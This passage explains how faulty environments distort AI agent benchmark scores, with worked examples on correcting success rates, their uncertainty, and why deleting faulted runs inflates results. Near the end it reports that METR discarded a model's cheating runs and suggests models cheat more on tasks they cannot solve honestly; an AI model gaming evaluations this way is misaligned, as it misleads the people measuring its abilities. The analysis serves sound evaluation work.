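Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 0.60 and agent B has 0.66. B relies more on a broken tool, so the environment turns 15% of its would-be successes into failures, compared with 5% of A's. If there are no false successes, the measured success rates are 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 for A and 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.561 for B, so the better agent ranks second. With A's share fixed at 5%, the order reverses once B's share exceeds 13.6%.

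Correcting both scores with the average error rate of 10% doesn't help, since it gives 0.633 for A and 0.623 for B. Each agent needs its own estimate of *a*. A shared correction is safe only when the fault affects the agents about equally. This was apparently the case with METR's seven faulty tasks, because removing them lengthened the time horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28%.

### How uncertain the correction is

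The formula's result looks exact even when its inputs are rough guesses from a handful of transcripts. All nine environments that *ProbeAgent* checked accepted their reference solutions, but if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 28% of such environments being broken. In its sample of 20 environments, six were faulty, which is compatible with a true share from 12% to 54%.

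Suppose a tester has 1,000 independent runs with 52% recorded success and reviews 50 failures and 50 successes, chosen at random. Nine of the failures are false (18%), as are two of the successes (4%). The corrected success rate is 0.52 × 0.96 + 0.48 × 0.18, or about 0.59, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.65. The recorded rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone. The correction brings the estimate closer to the truth on average, but it doubles that margin.

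A review of this size could not establish which of agents A and B has the higher true rate, because the rates differ by only six points. Reviewing 200 failures and 200 successes would reduce the margin of error from about six points to four.

Even these margins are too narrow if the runs share faults. Ten failures on one broken task all reflect the same fault, so a tester learns much less from 50 failures on five tasks than from 50 failures on 50 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a calculation that allows for this by repeatedly resampling the data and measuring how much the result varies. Each resample randomly draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. A tester could include the reviewers' verdicts in the same resampling.

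Reviewers' mistakes add another error, which a larger sample won't remove. If a reviewer attributes too many failures to the environment, as the two language models did on the airline tasks, *f* will be too high in every sample.

The estimator can also produce impossible values, such as a negative success rate when *q* is smaller than *s*. A negative rate usually means that *s* was estimated from different tasks or from too few runs. When *a* and *s* are large, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the inputs, so the tester would do better to repair the benchmark.

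### Why deleting failed runs raises the score

Deleting runs that hit a fault tends to raise the score, even though it looks like the most cautious choice because it avoids guessing what the agent would have done. This happens for two main reasons.

Deleting only the failed runs affected by a fault can overstate an agent's success rate, because agents sometimes succeed despite the fault. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and a broken tool affects 20 of its 100 runs. Ten of those 20 would have succeeded with a working tool, and in five of the ten the agent finds a way around the problem. If a tester checks only the failures and deletes the 15 affected runs among them, 45 successes remain in 85 runs, or 53%. Deleting all 20 affected runs would leave 40 successes in 80 runs, which is the correct 50%. To do this, the tester needs a record of every run the fault affected, including the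 successful ones.

The other reason is that faults are more common in long and difficult runs, which offer more opportunities for something to break. Suppose an agent attempts 100 short tasks and succeeds at 80% of them, and 100 long tasks and succeeds at 20%, for a true average of 50%. The sandbox crashes in 10% of the short runs and 40% of the long ones. Deleting every crashed run leaves 72 successes in 90 short runs and 12 in 60 long ones, so the average rises to 56%. The score is too high even though the tester deleted successes and failures at the same rate within each group, because short tasks now make up more of the sample. Calculating the success rates for short and long tasks separately, then weighting them equally as in the original sample, brings the average back to 50%.

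The reweighting fails if no runs remain for some kinds of task, as happened when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs. A model also probably cheats more on tasks it can't solve honestly. If so, discarding its cheating runs removes runs that would otherwise have failed, which would help explain why the estimate rose from 11.3 to 71 hours.

When a rerun is impossible, the tester can report a range instead of deleting runs. Suppose an evaluation has 520 successes, 400 ordinary failures and 80 failures that hit a fault. The success rate is 52% if all 80 count as failures and 60% if they all count as successes. Deleting those 80 runs gives 56.5% but hides how much the result depends on them. The range covers only the faults found among the failures, and any false successes among the 520 would lower both ends.
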